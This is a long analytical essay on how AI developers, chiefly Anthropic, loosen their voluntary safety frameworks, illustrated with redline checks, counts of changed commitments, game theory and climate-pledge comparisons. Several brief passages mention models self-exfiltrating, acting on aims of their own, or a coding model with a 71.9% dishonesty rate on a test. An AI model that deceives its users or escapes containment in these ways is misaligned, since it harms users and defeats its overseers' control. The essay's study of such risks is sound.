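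The threshold for automated AI research changed most. Version 3.0 applied it to a model that could compress two years of earlier progress into one. Anthropic clarified in April that this referred to the pace of AI progress as a whole, not the productivity of individual researchers. A later example from Anthropic starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

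In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. Suppose that progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain each year to a threefold gain without AI assistance, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9). Under version 3.4 this doesn't count, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI made a significant contribution. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and that a constant pace may not lead to one. The choice is defensible, but it means AI could be doing much of the company's research without triggering the policy. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

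Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. In April it announced that it had launched its "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how its data retention policies could help its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the work. A harder goal was to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February the company was only moderately confident it could do this. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties that ran from April to September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had set a measurable goal and a date in advance.

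On 19 October, Anthropic added a goal to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### The first big threshold under the new rules

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed that section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

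The public report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version and thought the public text understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the line in July. The review shows a strength of the new system, which let an outside group see confidential evidence and publicly disagree with Anthropic, although the company kept the right to redact confidential information from METR's account.

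Anthropic was selling shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The judgements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

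According to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that month that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. This was most likely the part for automated research.

This is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's argument about incentives, because Anthropic declared a threshold early, based on a forecast. Its duty to warn investors may have helped. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

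The declaration also shows that the February rewrite removed Anthropic's general duty to stop. Under version 2.2, a model that reached a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration would probably have needed ASL-4 security, roughly RAND's Level 4. If that security wasn't ready, Anthropic would have had to pause or publicly rely on its exception for rivals. Under version 3.4, the declaration instead commits Anthropic to its list of security, monitoring and testing projects, and to an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report.

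### Amodei's defence and the November statement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had defended the rewrite in October in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin had listed nine reasons to doubt the company, including its enormous spending on computing power and its decision to abandon unilateral commitments to slow or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer on the RSP as a claim that the changes were necessary for flexibility.

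Amodei defended Anthropic more broadly by arguing that it practises a "race to the top", raising the standard for everyone by showing that safer methods are workable. He listed things it had done for safety at a commercial cost, including its support for California's AI law, its strict biological safeguards and its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost the company a lot.

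They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. They don't show that it needed to drop the pause, since a company that makes a commitment gives up flexibility. Amodei also argued that the race to the top works much better when the company leading it is at the frontier. Anyone who believes this will think a pause hurts safety as well as profits, and will find it hard to justify pausing at any particular moment.

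On 18 November, the day before Anthropic launched its share sale, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the campaign, and its newsletter reports more than 1,000 signatories, including winners of Nobel prizes, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories accused Anthropic of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the withdrawal of its commitment to pause as evidence.

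A thousand signatures don't establish whether version 3.0 was a mistake, and the signatories, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should have done instead. But they had a strong example in Anthropic, which had declared eight days earlier that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, while its policy gave it no general duty to stop. At the end of the month, Anthropic did delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the delay as voluntary.

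## How common is loosening, and how can an outsider recognise it?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not all loosen their commitments in the same way, and some of the ways leave no trace in the published text. Nine are worth looking for:

- deleting the text, as Google did with its weapons pledge;
- raising a threshold, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it stopped rating a model Critical for letting anyone make a known biological weapon;
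- narrowing the scope, as Anthropic did when it left nuclear weapons out of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy;
- turning a duty into a goal, as Anthropic did when its standard for stopping state-level thieves became a recommendation to the industry;
- adding an exception, such as OpenAI's competitor clause;
- starving the budget, as OpenAI did when it refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power;
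- dissolving the unit, as OpenAI did with the same team ten months after announcing it;
- missing a deadline without consequence, as xAI did when it promised a final framework within three months of its February 2025 draft and published it in August;
- reinterpreting a rule when something triggers it, as OpenAI did when it let some work on Astra continue under a rule to "halt further development".

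Outsiders usually hear of budget cuts, closed teams and lenient readings from staff or journalists, but they can find changes of wording for themselves.

### How to read a redline

A redline marks every change from the previous version of a document. Anthropic publishes one for most of its policy updates, and for other companies a reader can make one with any tool that compares two files. Most of the marks will be harmless changes to headings, spelling and cross-references. Six checks help to find the rest:

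1. Find the verbs of duty. "Must" and "will" are stronger than "aim to", which is stronger than "may" or "consider".
2. Find the trigger, and see whether a number, a test or a date has changed or gone.
3. Check the scope, meaning which models, dangers and attackers the rule covers.
4. Look for exceptions, especially in footnotes and definitions.
5. See who decides, and whether a named committee or an outsider has lost a role.
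6. Compare the date of the change with the date when the rule was next likely to apply.

These checks show whether the wording got looser, not whether the old rule deserved to survive.

### A footnote about insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, dated 14 May 2025, is a good exercise in recognising loosening because it changed so little. Anthropic called it a minor revision. It amended one footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, the part of ASL-3 that deals with theft of model weights. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as expert employees secretly working for a foreign government. The new one excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

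The duty, the trigger and the decision-makers stayed the same, but the scope narrowed more than it appears to have. The standard had excluded insiders only if they were both highly skilled and compromised by a state, and after the change it excluded those who met either condition.

| Insider | Explicitly excluded before? | Explicitly excluded after? |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled employee acting alone | No | No |
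| Expert engineer stealing for money | No | Yes |
| Unskilled employee whom a foreign government blackmails | No | Yes |
| Expert engineer working for a foreign government | Yes | Yes |

The sixth check is the damaging one, because Anthropic edited the standard just before declaring that it had met it. Eight days after the edit, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under the standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the protections before any of its models needed them.

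The edit can fairly be defended on the grounds that an expert with legitimate access is much harder to stop than an outside hacker, and that a standard nobody can meet tempts a company to exaggerate. Anthropic also published the edit with a redline. Its plans from October 2024 included a programme against insider threats and tests that simulated insider attacks, and the new footnote doesn't prevent either. But Anthropic had described those plans as non-binding, and it could have corrected the footnote in version 2.1, six weeks earlier. The experts it excluded are also among the people best placed to steal the weights. The edit was a small re-decoupling, because the standard had been driving the company's security work and then covered less just as it took effect. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's actual security got any worse.

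Version 2.1 had partly tightened the policy. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### From three months to six

In October 2024, when it published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic said that the extra days had let its staff do better work and that a longer interval would avoid rushed tests.

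In this case the duty to test remained, but one of its triggers changed. A fourfold rise in effective compute still triggered testing, so a much larger model would still need to be tested promptly. The looser rule mattered for models that improve through fine-tuning or better tools, without much more computing power, because they could now go six months without a full assessment.

The three-day overrun was about 3% of the interval, and a two-week grace period would have covered it. Anthropic has a better argument for the longer interval, based on another lapse it disclosed at the same time. Some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such tests can make a dangerous model look harmless, so testing half as often but properly might protect people better, although a checklist would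 also have helped at either interval. The timing is also less suspicious than with the insider footnote, because Anthropic was still seven months from activating ASL-3. The change looks partly like the repair of a means–ends gap, but Anthropic missed the deadline and then doubled the interval, so it hasn't shown that the deadline was binding.

The same revision also softened the pause commitment. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the update. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to stop training a model that matched one needing ASL-3 security until that security was in place. The policy's scope also narrowed. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the first policy covered containment, which includes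 stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, while the second covered only security against theft.

### The other developers

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The third, version 3.0, added new dangers, such as manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions, but became vaguer about the old ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared it line by line with version 2.0 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In version 2.0, one threshold applied when AI substantially sped up AI development, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened". Google DeepMind had also promised that it "will" update its safety cases,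 the arguments that a model is safe enough, but under version 3.0 it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". Version 3.0 also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".

According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 also lets Google DeepMind justify a release partly by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose, and the company hasn't specified how it would calculate this. OpenAI's competitor clause at least requires a public acknowledgement. The danger in both clauses is that the baseline can rise with each release. If three companies in turn each allow a tenth more risk than the last release, the third release carries about a third more risk than the starting point (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33).

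In April 2026 Google DeepMind mostly tightened the framework. Version 3.1 changed 16 existing commitments in substance, making ten stricter and six weaker by Zhu's count. The company clearly identified eight of the stricter changes in its changelog, but none of the weaker ones.

Meta's 2025 framework instructed the company not to release a model it rated high-risk. The April 2026 version changed that instruction to "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta listed the change in its changelog. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old text also instructed Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, and the new one requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Meta was less open in March 2025, when it replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The replacement covered only models that exceed the most capable ones available, where the earlier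 file had also covered models that match them. Like Google DeepMind, Meta had also tied a threshold to other companies' models. The threshold applied only if Meta's model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release could lift the restriction.

xAI has revised its framework repeatedly and has never published an account of what changed. Its February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. By August it "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside testing had gone. In December 2025 it still had a numerical limit for releasing a model, which had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this with a general judgement about whether each risk was acceptable. A model that lies in nearly half of such cases is hardly reassuring, so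 the old limit was lax, but an outsider could at least have checked it.

Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog described the edit as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so someone reading only the changelog couldn't tell whether the reviews would become more or less frequent.

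### The promises made in Seoul

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework. Seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection published their first one that month, which suggests the deadline worked, though xAI's was only a draft. Other signatories took no visible action. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded in July 2026 that the Chinese signatory Z.ai had no published framework, and urged the French signatory Mistral to publish a full one.

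The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but reports on individual models have sometimes come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise, and the company replied that it was honouring its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. Neither delay is clearly a breach, because the Seoul text set no date for such reports and let companies withhold sensitive information. Unlike the framework promise, the reporting promise had no usable trigger, which is one of the four tests of a binding commitment.

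### Counting the changes

Zhu's study is the best evidence on how common loosening is. It covers twelve revisions by seven developers and follows 710 commitments from one version to the next. A change counts only if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strong the duty is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in this sense, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding place.

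| Revision | Changed commitments that became weaker, moved or disappeared | Changes that the company did not clearly announce |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 82% | 56% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 93% | 67% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 94% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 74% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 38% | 48% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 46% | 67% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 69% | 86% |
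| Naver, July 2026 | 73% | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions together | 65% | No account published |

The middle column excludes the 173 new commitments that the developers added, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counts as an improvement, weakening makes up a little under half of all the changes. That is still a lot, but it is more consistent with companies replacing old promises with new ones than with companies simply dropping them.

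The right-hand column shows how far a reader can rely on a company's own summary. For 30% of the changes, the summary didn't mention the general subject. For another 34%, it named the subject but not how it had changed, as with Microsoft's "adjusting". Companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings clearly, against 52% of strengthenings. Vague descriptions account for nearly all of this gap, since companies left out similar shares of weakenings (33%) and strengthenings (30%) altogether. The evidence therefore better supports accusing companies of describing weakenings vaguely than of concealing them, though Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

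Even a long explanation can omit a change. Anthropic's roughly 14,000-word account of version 3.0 explained the end of the pause in detail but didn't mention the removal of the fourfold compute trigger for testing. A patient reader can find such changes in a redline. In the one redlined update that Zhu traced, Anthropic's version 3.1, the redline marked all five substantive changes, but two of them were missing or unclear in the company's prose summaries.

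AI models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding behind these percentages and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The results show no sign of bias towards Anthropic, whose revisions were among the worst. Zhu also counts a change as weaker if it strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others. Without those cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

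A bigger limit is that the count gives every commitment equal weight, so the end of Anthropic's pause counts the same as Microsoft's less frequent meeting. A weaker commitment is also not necessarily worse, since a longer testing interval counts as a weakening even if the tests improve. And many of these promises had little force to begin with. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. So the 75% measures how often the wording loosens, and the rate of re-decoupling must be lower because some of those rules had never governed a decision.

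### Grading what companies do

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score companies' conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no questions, then answered these for 16 companies from what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

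The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The average there was 17% according to the paper's abstract and 22.9% according to its results section. The lower figure fits the individual companies' scores, which together came to about 8 of 48 possible points. But a zero means only that a company published no adequate evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. The scoring could also be too generous, since companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio. The study found incomplete evidence of compliance, but because Wang and colleagues assessed the companies only once, it can't show whether compliance was rising or falling.

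The Future of Life Institute's index repeats its measurements. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta had risen from a D in the previous edition, and xAI had fallen from a D. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

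The finding about pauses matches the text of the frameworks and is more useful than the grades. Anthropic received a C+ in both this edition and the previous one, even though it withdrew its commitment to pause between them. Good marks for transparency can hide a large loss in the overall grade, and small changes in grades may come from the two new indicators or the new panel member. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and companies score higher on its indicators if they answer its own survey and endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company could reasonably decline to do either without being less safe.

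Nobody has a comparable count of inadequate budgets, dissolved teams or self-serving reinterpretations of commitments, because companies rarely publish the information needed to make one. Wang and colleagues asked a related question, whether each of the 16 companies could show that it gave its trust and safety teams adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection could.

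## Why do commitments give way when they start to cost something?

A company can sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model and later find that keeping the promise no longer seems worth it, even if everything has happened as it expected. Economists call this time inconsistency, which occurs when the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses examples from government to explain why commitments give way. Suppose a government wants to keep a flood plain free of houses, so it announces that it will never pay for levees there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Governments face a similar temptation with patents. The promise of a temporary monopoly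 encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

As Kydland and Prescott stressed, an official deciding whether to build levees can weigh every future consequence correctly and still produce a bad result, because the people the announcement was meant to influence have already acted. A law against building on the flood plain would have avoided the problem.

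An AI company gets most of the benefit of a safety pledge before it has to act on it. Publishing the pledge attracts staff who care about safety, reassures customers and may persuade lawmakers to put off regulation. By the time a model reaches the threshold that requires a delay, perhaps three years later, the staff have joined and the lawmakers have turned to other issues. Keeping the pledge would still help people trust the company's next promise, but that may be worth much less than the company would lose by delaying the model.

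Some people doubted that AI companies would keep their safety commitments, though many took them at their word. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that AI companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for them won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. By their argument, even a company that starts out caring about safety would have to put profit first.

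Google and Anthropic both attributed their reversals to changes in the world. Such changes can justify revising a promise, but time inconsistency makes the explanation less convincing, because the companies would have been tempted to reverse course anyway. It also matters whether the company foresaw the change. Anthropic's first policy already contained an exception for reckless rivals, so competition can't have been a complete surprise.

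### What has to outweigh the cost

A company that acts on its own interests and values will keep a commitment if

C < pR + qL + V

where:

- C is the cost of complying;
- p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach;
- R is what the company's reputation would lose if they did;
- q is the chance of a legal penalty;
- L is the size of that penalty;
- V is the value the company itself places on restraint.

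Here is an invented example. A company would lose $600 million by delaying a model as its policy requires. There is a 90% chance that outsiders would notice a breach, and the bad publicity would cost $200 million in lost customers and staff. There is also an even chance of a $1 million fine, which Gallagher gives as the maximum for one violation of California's AI law. The outside pressure on the company is worth

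0.9 × $200m + 0.5 × $1m = $180.5m

so the company will keep its commitment only if it values restraint at more than $419.5 million. The fine makes almost no difference. If it were certain, the company would need to value restraint at $419 million instead. And $600 million is not an extravagant cost for a leading developer. Gallagher reported in 2026 that Anthropic was nearing revenue of $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company would earn $600 million in about eleven days.

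Whether the commitment holds therefore depends mostly on V, which outsiders can neither measure nor enforce. V can also fall without anyone becoming less sincere. A new chief executive may care less about the promise, or the current one may decide that the company does more for safety by staying ahead of its rivals than by stopping.

The company can also rewrite its policy first, which is cheaper than breaking it. There is then no breach, so the legal term falls to zero. If the company announces the new version, people are certain to notice, so p rises to 1, but they can only accuse it of changing its mind. Suppose that accusation costs the company $50 million instead of $200 million. The company now has to value restraint at more than $550 million to keep the original rule. Zhu found that companies often describe such changes vaguely, which lowers p too.

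A company can also escape a commitment without rewriting it, by deciding that it doesn't apply. According to Gallagher, xAI published a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test in August 2025, and a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said the limit was not meant for a coding model. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, a rating that appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did not find it ambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

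Nobody could estimate these numbers accurately for a real company, but the condition still helps show where a promise is weak. If keeping the promise depends almost entirely on V, the promise is about as reliable as the people currently in charge.

### A game between two companies

The cost of complying also depends on what rivals do. Suppose companies A and B have each promised to maintain expensive safeguards, and each must decide whether to keep its promise. The table shows each company's payoff, with higher numbers being better.

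| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its promise, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. So A does better by dropping its promise whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop their promises and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the idea to rival economies by measuring each side's security as its own AI capability minus some fraction of its opponent's. By this measure, a side that pauses while the other continues becomes less secure.

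The outcome changes if each company promises to keep its safeguards only as long as the other does, and each can immediately see what the other is doing. A can no longer get 4, because B will drop its safeguards as soon as A does. Each company now gets 3 if it keeps its safeguards and 2 if it drops them, so both keep their promises. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a formal version in which players hand their decisions to programs that can respond to one another. Cooperation then becomes stable even in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

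This makes competitor clauses look better. If every developer had one, each would know that loosening its own safeguards would allow the others to loosen theirs, which might discourage it from going first. But this only works if companies can check each other's safeguards. Otherwise, a company may assume that a rival has loosened its safeguards and loosen its own in response, or it may loosen them secretly and hope that nobody finds out.

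Whether cheating beats keeping the promise depends on how long the rival takes to find out and respond. If the payoffs in the table are for one quarter, a company that keeps its promise all year gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, provided its rival does the same. A company that secretly drops its safeguards gets 4 in each quarter until the rival responds, and 2 in each quarter after that. If the rival takes one quarter, cheating brings 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10, which is less than keeping the promise brings. If the rival takes three quarters, cheating brings 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14, which is more.

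Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached the same conclusion with a more realistic model, in which two companies can change their speed of development at any time. Restraint is harder to sustain when the companies can hide their newest systems until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. AI companies do use models internally before releasing them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* likewise points out that players usually have only partial access to one another.

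### Do companies overstate the race?

The race is a convenient excuse, and there is a good argument that companies exaggerate it. The payoffs in the table leave out the disaster that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. Suppose that if either company drops its safeguards, there is a 30% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. A company that drops its safeguards alone can then expect 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise. Self-interest alone would be enough for both companies to keep their promises, as long as each expected the other to do so.

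The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the leading company gets too far ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The companies race when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Faster safety research and more patient companies both favour restraint. A developer that warns of catastrophe therefore can't assume that competition forces it to race, because the danger it describes also gives its rivals a reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that when Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development at the frontier, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him.

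But a company can't choose its rivals' behaviour. In the example with the 30% risk, if B has dropped its safeguards, A's expected payoff is 1.4 if it drops its own and 0.7 if it keeps them. Two companies can therefore get stuck in a race even if both would prefer restraint. There are also more than two developers, and the least worried of them may determine how fast the others move.

Experimental evidence suggests that people respond strongly to a rival's carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played a development race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. But unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.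 Players made unsafe choices about as often in the 60% group as in the 90% group. They were more likely to make one if their opponent had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that they were also more likely to if they had fallen behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan their analysis of opponents' behaviour in advance, and the risk in their game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and everybody else. With those reservations, the experiment supports both sides. Pressure from a rival can make people careless, but so might a false belief that the rival is careless. If so, a company that exaggerates the race could help start one. Pressure from rivals is a good reason for a company to make its promise conditional on what others do, but a weaker reason to give up the promise before anyone has broken theirs.

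### What companies paid for dropping climate pledges

Climate pledges are older than AI safety frameworks, so many of them have already come due. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (about 9%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the outcome. Some had switched to a more ambitious goal. But Jiang and colleagues could work out the results for some of the 320 from disclosed emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed their targets.

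*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that the Finnish airline Finnair had set a climate goal for 2020, but when that year arrived, its financial statements didn't mention it. The statements listed new goals for 2025 and 2045 instead.

Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. Failure had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of news coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals. Yet companies' ratings and the tone of their coverage had improved when they announced the targets. If press coverage is the measure, p in the keep-or-drop condition was about 3%, and the company in the invented example would have to value restraint at $593.5 million to keep its promise.

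Kraft Heinz and FedEx were exceptions. Both admitted missing their targets, and the failures made headlines. In the days around the coverage, their shares did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected, respectively, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that R can be large when p is high. Jiang and colleagues worried that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than companies that hide it. They also found that more targets disappeared in countries where the law required environmental disclosure, possibly because companies there were under more pressure and found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it.

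The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a UN-backed group whose members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments down to net zero by 2050. It began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Six of the largest US banks left in December 2024 and early January 2025. The alliance gave its members more flexibility over their targets in April 2025, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but it still closed that October.

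Many people blamed the banking alliance's collapse on Donald Trump's election, and some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, so staying had become harder than the banks expected. Keeping the promises was also about to get harder. In Reccessary's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses*, the campaigner Allison Fajans-Turner said that the banks would soon have had to produce detailed transition plans and were "getting cold feet". The climate finance researcher Truzaar Dordi called the election a catalyst for a process that had already started.

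Investors seem to have taken the promise seriously only at the beginning. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that the founding members' share prices fell by 2% on average when they joined, presumably because investors expected them to keep an expensive promise. Later arrivals and departures had no significant effect. Hartanto and colleagues, who studied 102 listed banks, also found that leaving cost nothing on average. But on several of the days when banks left, the remaining members' shares fell. The remaining members were in the position of the company that gets 1 in the two-firm game, still bound by a promise that its rivals have dropped.

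### Would an AI company pay more?

AI companies are easier to watch than a thousand industrial firms, because there are only a few leading developers and journalists and campaigners read their policies closely. So p is much higher than 3% when a developer deletes a famous pledge, but it may be no higher when a company refuses a safety team's request for computing power. A breach is also harder to prove than a missed emissions target, because many AI thresholds depend on the company's own judgement rather than on a number and a date. The warning about punishing honesty may apply too. Anthropic explained at length why it ended its pause commitment and became the target of a campaign, while xAI has never published an account of its revisions. But critics had other reasons to single out Anthropic.

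Nobody appears to have published a study of how investors or customers react when an AI company withdraws a safety commitment. Share prices can't provide much evidence, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when it rewrote its framework. The nearest research on investors, *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026), compared companies' shares in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Companies with poor environmental, social and governance ratings did 4 percentage points worse than those with good ones, and the effect was strongest for data privacy and security. Investors therefore seem to care how companies manage AI's social risks, but the study doesn't show that they would penalize a company for withdrawing a safety commitment.

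The best evidence about customers comes from the weekend after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed a deal. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, and that Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) took Claude's rise as a sign that Anthropic's principles and its commercial interests may be more compatible than critics had assumed.

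The effect on OpenAI was smaller than the first figure suggests. In Lee's data, ChatGPT's daily US users fell only 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May. But *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) noted that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users and that many people were choosing Google's Gemini. Google was also supplying the Pentagon, so objections to military work can't explain much of that shift.

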